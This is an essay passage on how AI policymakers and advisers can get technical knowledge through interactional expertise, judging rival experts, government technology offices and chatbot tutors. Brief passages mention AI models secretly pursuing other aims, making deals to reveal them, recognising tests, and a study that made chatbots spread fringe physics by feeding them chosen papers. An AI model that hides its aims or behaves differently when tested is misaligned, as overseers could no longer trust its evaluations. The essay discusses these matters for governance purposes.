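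When Forethought was recruiting in 2025, its staff publicly discussed whether they had this weakness. One researcher thought that most of Forethought's work built on a fairly narrow set of views about AI, partly by deferring to people outside the organisation. The researcher worried that the combined result was sometimes incoherent, because it is hard to notice that you reject a background assumption in someone else's model.

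One example was proposals to make deals with AI systems that might be secretly working against their developers. The researcher thought these proposals depended on unstated assumptions about what kind of entities AI systems would be. For instance, a company could promise to preserve a model's weights if the model admitted to having other aims. But the other party to this deal could be the weights, one running copy, or the character the model is playing in that conversation, and a promise about the weights may have no value to the other two.

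A colleague agreed that most of the staff had similar views but thought this was mostly not because of deference. The discussion doesn't show how many had reached those views independently. A newer member of staff, who used to do empirical research, worried that Forethought was a bit of an echo chamber. They also missed getting quicker feedback from reality.

They also disagreed about how different a new colleague should be. One thought hiring people with fundamentally different assumptions would be frustrating and unproductive, though a week's visit from them might be great. Another was very keen to find somebody who didn't believe in an intelligence explosion at all. A third thought the team lacked deep empirical knowledge.

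Forethought combines general researchers with some technical help. Its staff are "generalists from lots of different backgrounds", according to the description of its mentoring stream at MATS. It also collaborates with researchers at Redwood Research, which does technical work on AI safety, and one member of staff works with AI companies on ways to audit models for secret loyalties. Forethought wants to hire people who think about future architectures, to add knowledge that its generalists lack. An engineer who knows today's transformers thoroughly would not necessarily have that knowledge, because the job is to work out what might replace them.

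## Can colleagues, advisers or AI tools supply the missing knowledge?

A lawyer who has never trained a model can ask an engineer, a senator can ask an adviser, and anyone can ask a chatbot. This can save months of study, but the person asking still has to know what to ask and whether to believe the answer.

### Learning to talk like a specialist

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a specialist's work, from interactional expertise, which is fluency in the specialist's language without the ability to do the work. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), they argue that someone can become fully fluent by spending enough time in conversation with specialists, and that this person's technical judgements can then be as good as a practitioner's. They think that managers of technical projects, peer reviewers, and coaches who don't play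 the sport themselves all depend on interactional expertise.

An interactional expert on LLMs would know why evaluators distrust a certain benchmark and which of their objections are serious, but could not fix a failed training run. This expertise requires research literacy (level 2) and a lot of knowledge that specialists share in conversation but rarely write down.

Collins tested the idea on himself. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, he spent more time with physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves (ripples in spacetime) than with his fellow sociologists. He could not do their calculations or help build their detectors. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a test in which a physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to another gravitational-wave physicist. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers,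 knowing that one set was his. Seven could not tell which, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

The test was easier than it sounds, because the organisers banned mathematical questions, asked nothing personal and edited out obvious signs of each person's style. It also had only nine judges. Collins showed that he could explain and judge ideas in the field, but not that he could do physics. Even this had taken him nearly ten years of immersion, often with more than half a dozen flights a year to conferences and workshops.

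In 2015, after several years of less contact with the physicists, he took a more elaborate test. He answered eight new questions, and so did three gravitational-wave physicists, three other physicists from the same department and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers read the answers in random order and scored each from one to four points, for a maximum total of 32.

| Who answered | Average mark from four gravitational-wave physicists | Average mark from two social scientists |
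|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Other physicists | 19 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 19 |

The gravitational-wave physicists rated Collins almost as highly as their own colleagues, but rated the other physicists only slightly above the social scientists, so a degree in a neighbouring subject was evidently not enough. A government office could have a similar problem if it hired a robotics specialist to judge tests of language models. The social scientists who marked the answers gave every group about the same score, so they could not have told a good adviser from a poor one. However, the groups were tiny, so small differences between the scores mean little.

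Collins thought the result understated how much he had lost. When asked why engineers might build a detector underground, he answered that the main reason was to avoid changes in air density caused by wind, and he thought the physicists had got it wrong. His answer had been right ten years earlier, but researchers had since found that tiny ripples in the ground were the bigger problem. Knowledge of LLMs probably goes out of date even faster.

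Interactional expertise is especially useful for asking questions. In 2000, Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build two gravitational-wave detectors. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had reduced noise to the necessary level, so the 4-kilometre detectors would reach their target simply by being longer. Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", a technique the larger detectors would need. It hadn't, and Barish agreed that power recycling could introduce new noise, though he considered the noise a routine technical problem. An official who hears that a model has passed its safety tests could similarly ask whether the tested version had the same tools as the one on sale.

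Few people in AI governance could pass a test like Collins's, and most don't need to. Collins and Evans suggest that people who would fail ask which questions they would get wrong and whether those matter for their work. Someone writing rules for model testing probably doesn't need to know much about attention layers, but does need to understand how evaluators try to get the best performance out of a model.

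### Whom to believe

Even specialists have to take most of what they know on trust. Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) describes a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a particular number. Hardwig concludes that a layperson can rationally believe a claim if they have good reason to think an expert has good reasons for it. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

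Hardwig also argues that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for the expert's claim. Almassi rejects this in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, and for practical purposes Almassi seems right. If engineers are usually correct when they call a safeguard easy to remove, then hearing one say so is evidence that it is.

When even the best experts disagree, Hardwig thinks a layperson should suspend judgement or, if that isn't possible, accept that the choice has no rational basis. A legislator often has to vote anyway. Goldman is somewhat more hopeful. His *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between two experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what other experts think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

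Some of this evidence is hard to see from outside the field. In 1996, the physicist Joe Weber published a paper linking bursts of gamma rays to gravitational waves he believed he had detected. None of the other physicists Collins asked about the paper had read it. Weber had lost his credibility with them, but the paper looked respectable to an outsider. Almost twenty years later, it passed the automatic screening of a physics preprint server.

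In 1992, the physicist Joseph Weber wrote to his representatives in Congress that detectors like LIGO's were a waste of money. A congressional aide could not have judged this claim by reading the letter, but a few phone calls would have shown that Weber had little support among other physicists. A policy team can likewise ask a technical colleague whom other researchers take seriously.

### A dispute between three pioneers

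A researcher's standing in the field can be a poor guide too. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on neural networks that they pursued for years when most AI researchers thought other methods were more promising. Hinton and Bengio now think AI poses a serious danger to human survival, while LeCun thinks people greatly exaggerate that danger. All five of Goldman's kinds of evidence bear on their dispute.

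A novice can partly follow their arguments. LeCun has compared making AI safe to making jet engines safe, which engineers achieved through years of careful work. A novice can see that the comparison has a weakness, because an engine can't recognise a test, but judging how much this matters takes more knowledge. Goldman suggests checking whether each expert can answer the other's points, but warns that a polished debater can seem better informed than they are. In June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark debated LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Toronto. About two-thirds of the audience thought AI was an existential threat beforehand, and slightly fewer did afterwards.

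Hinton and Bengio can point to many supporters. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But Goldman shows that extra supporters add nothing if they merely repeat someone else's opinion. Suppose a novice thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and an expert who endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones endorses it. The odds become

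0.8 / 0.2 = 4 to 1, or 80%

If a second expert, equally reliable and fully independent, agrees, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the second expert agrees with the first 90% of the time whether the first is right or wrong, the odds are

4 × (0.9 / 0.9) = 4 to 1

The statement is not an independent second opinion, because the people who signed it had read many of the same arguments, and some may have signed because Hinton had. A 2023 survey of AI researchers is better evidence because it wasn't limited to people who had chosen to speak out. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome, which is high enough to justify concern but far below the estimates of the most worried researchers.

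The opinions of other experts also give little reason to trust one of the three men over the others. They share the Turing Award, and Hinton also won a Nobel Prize in 2024. These prizes are for technical work on neural networks and are little evidence of who can predict how societies will handle AI.

All three have had interests that could affect their views. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, while the company opposed some strict proposals to regulate AI. He has since left to start a company developing an alternative to LLMs. Bengio leads a nonprofit that raises money to build safer AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 and said this allowed him to speak freely about AI's risks, so his interest in the outcome is the least obvious.

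Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because a prediction that only an expert could assess when it was made can later become easy for anyone to check. In 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and many struggle to hire enough. In January 2022, LeCun said that a model trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table moves the object on it. Chatbots could soon answer questions about such situations correctly. Each man was wrong in the direction of his general outlook, but one famous mistake is too little evidence to establish a track record. Forecasting tournaments are more informative because they record everyone's answers to the same questions.

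None of this gives a novice a clear reason to side with either camp. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether a novice can reliably reach a better justified judgement by weighing up rival experts. But a policymaker doesn't always have to pick a side. A rule that developers must report serious incidents, for example, could be worth having even if LeCun is right.

Novices can do better in narrower disputes. In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles and found that their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles got harder. Critics objected that the researchers had included some river-crossing puzzles with no solution and counted the models' answers as failures. Anyone with patience can check this without knowing how the models work. Critics also objected that the models ran out of space. In the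 Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, n discs take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves, or over 300,000 tokens at ten tokens a move, and the researchers had set a limit of 64,000. But ten discs take only 1,023 moves, which would easily fit, and some models failed with ten, so a reader at level 2 can see that the critics were partly right.

### Technical advisers in government

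Governments can employ people to make these assessments. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, sat on its board. For each major study, the staff consulted a panel of outside experts and interested groups. OTA's reports generally set out options without recommending one.

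One of the OTA's studies was much like an assessment of a model evaluation. In 1983, the OTA reported that polygraphs, or lie detectors, might be of some use in investigating a particular crime, but that there was very little evidence they worked for screening employees. In 1988, Congress banned most private employers from using them for screening. Members did not need to know how a polygraph measures sweating, because someone they trusted had read the studies. The report was not the only reason for the ban, since unions and civil liberties groups had also campaigned against the tests.

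The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of roughly $20 million a year when a new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Critics said that it was slow, that other agencies could do its work, and that it leaned towards the Democrats. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could revive the office by funding it again.

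The closest successor is a science and technology team set up in 2019 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The team has grown to more than 100 people and has published several assessments of AI. But it also audits federal science programmes, so it can't spend all its time advising legislators. Technologists on placement fellowships also help Congress.

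The new AI offices belong to governments rather than legislatures, and can do technical work that the OTA never did. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and runs its own tests on leading models. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff that year, but that figure includes lawyers, economists and policy specialists, because the office also enforces the AI Act. CAISI, the American counterpart, has been much smaller than the British institute. A large staff is useful only if it includes people with the right specialism. Collins's second test suggests that two good engineers who have evaluated language models may be more help than ten who have not.

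### When the experts work for the companies

The main objection to relying on other people's knowledge is that many of those who know most about frontier models work for the companies that governments want to regulate. These companies have access to unreleased models, training data and failed experiments that outsiders don't see. An official who relies on their engineers for facts could also adopt their views.

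This doesn't necessarily lead to weak regulation. A company might sincerely believe that its technology is dangerous and propose safeguards that only large companies can afford. Engineers may also assume that problems have engineering solutions, and so direct an official's attention to better tests when the more important question is whether anyone should sell the product.

Evidence from medicine suggests that the source of funding is at least a warning sign. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. Nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions in 38% of cases, and company-funded studies in 5%. Suppose both groups studied equally good drugs and the nonprofits were always right, so 62% of the drugs deserved a favourable conclusion. Company-funded studies were favourable 95% of the time. Even if they approved every drug that deserved it, the chance that a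 drug they approved was good would be only

0.62 / 0.95 ≈ 65%

The reader would have learned almost nothing from the company-funded study. The companies may have had a better record than this, since they could have chosen to fund studies of their most promising drugs. A developer's report on its own model raises the same problem, and readers can learn more from its unfavourable results than from its favourable ones.

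Independent evaluators can supply some of the missing knowledge. When a developer publishes a model's weights, evaluators don't need its permission to test the model, which is how CAISI could check DeepSeek's claims about V4-Pro. With a closed model, evaluators usually depend on the developer for access and may hesitate to publish findings that would annoy it. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading companies had not let the British institute test their models before release, although they had agreed to such testing in principle. By the end of that year, the British and American institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Access had improved, but it was still voluntary. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand information and access to a model, so the AI Office depends less on developers' goodwill.

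Governments can also hire experts away from AI companies. In 2025, UK AISI advertised research posts at £65,000 to £145,000, which is a lot for the British civil service but far less than the best-paid researchers earn at those companies. It has still attracted senior people, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI. So governments can attract some experts without matching private salaries, though these examples don't show how many others turned the institute down.

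Hiring from companies doesn't fully answer the objection, because new officials bring their old assumptions and friendships and may hope to return to industry. A government can require them to sell their shares and wait before taking another industry job, but these rules don't remove the influence of their former colleagues' thinking. Having some advisers from universities or other safety-critical industries would help, as would asking a company's critics to respond to its claims in writing. The OTA's panels did something similar by including people with opposing interests.

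### Chatbots as tutors

Chatbots are the cheapest source of technical knowledge, and they can be good teachers. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared how much 194 Harvard physics students learned from an AI tutor and from a well-taught class. The students learned more from the tutor, and in less time. However, the researchers had designed the tutor for these lessons and given it worked solutions, so it was much less likely to make mistakes than an ordinary chatbot.

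Other studies show that people can get a lot of help from a chatbot and learn little. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without chatbots. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those without averaged 67%. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who simply had it write the code.

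The lesson probably applies to policy staff learning about language models, although these studies did not examine them. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise an evaluation report may get a good summary without becoming any better at reading reports. It would be more useful to read the report first, write down what it shows, and then ask the chatbot for objections.

Users also have to notice when a chatbot is wrong. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people tended to overestimate the accuracy of models' answers. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Collins and Evans describe a similar problem with popular science, in which a clear explanation makes readers feel they understand something they don't.

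Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, deliberately made two chatbots unreliable. For each of two physics subjects, they collected ten papers from a fringe science website, uploaded them to a custom version of ChatGPT, and told it to treat them as authoritative. One subject was the fine-structure constant, a number that describes the strength of electromagnetism and that no accepted theory can predict. The altered chatbot claimed the constant could be derived in several ways, including from the golden ratio. Two physicists scored the ordinary chatbot's answers 6 to 10 out of 10 and the altered chatbots' answers 2 or less. The team's non-physicists said they could not have told the difference without the physicists' help.

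Choosing the papers for each subject took only about ten hours, and the model did not need retraining. However, the researchers did not test the answers on members of the public. The ordinary chatbot also gave good answers, partly because mainstream physics dominates what people write about these subjects.

Chatbots may be less dependable on new developments in AI. When a company releases a model, much of the early writing about it comes from the company or repeats its announcement. A chatbot that summarises this material could pass on the company's view, and the chatbot's developer may be a competitor of that company. A chatbot also has no direct experience of the research community, so its answers may not reflect the fact that specialists ignore a respectable-looking paper, as they ignored Weber's.

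A mistaken question can mislead a chatbot too. Collins and colleagues asked several models to write a paper about an invented discovery involving a neutron star ten times as heavy as the sun. Neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 suns, but only one or two of the models pointed this out. A staffer who asked for a memo on how the EU's compute threshold limits what customers can do with a model might likewise get a fluent one, even though the threshold doesn't count customers' use.

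Even rare errors add up. If a chatbot gets each factual claim right 95% of the time, the chance that a memo with 20 independent claims contains at least one error is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If the reader catches a quarter of the errors, the chance that at least one remains is still about 53%. If the memo's recommendation depends on only three of its 20 claims, an expert colleague might be able to check those three in half an hour.
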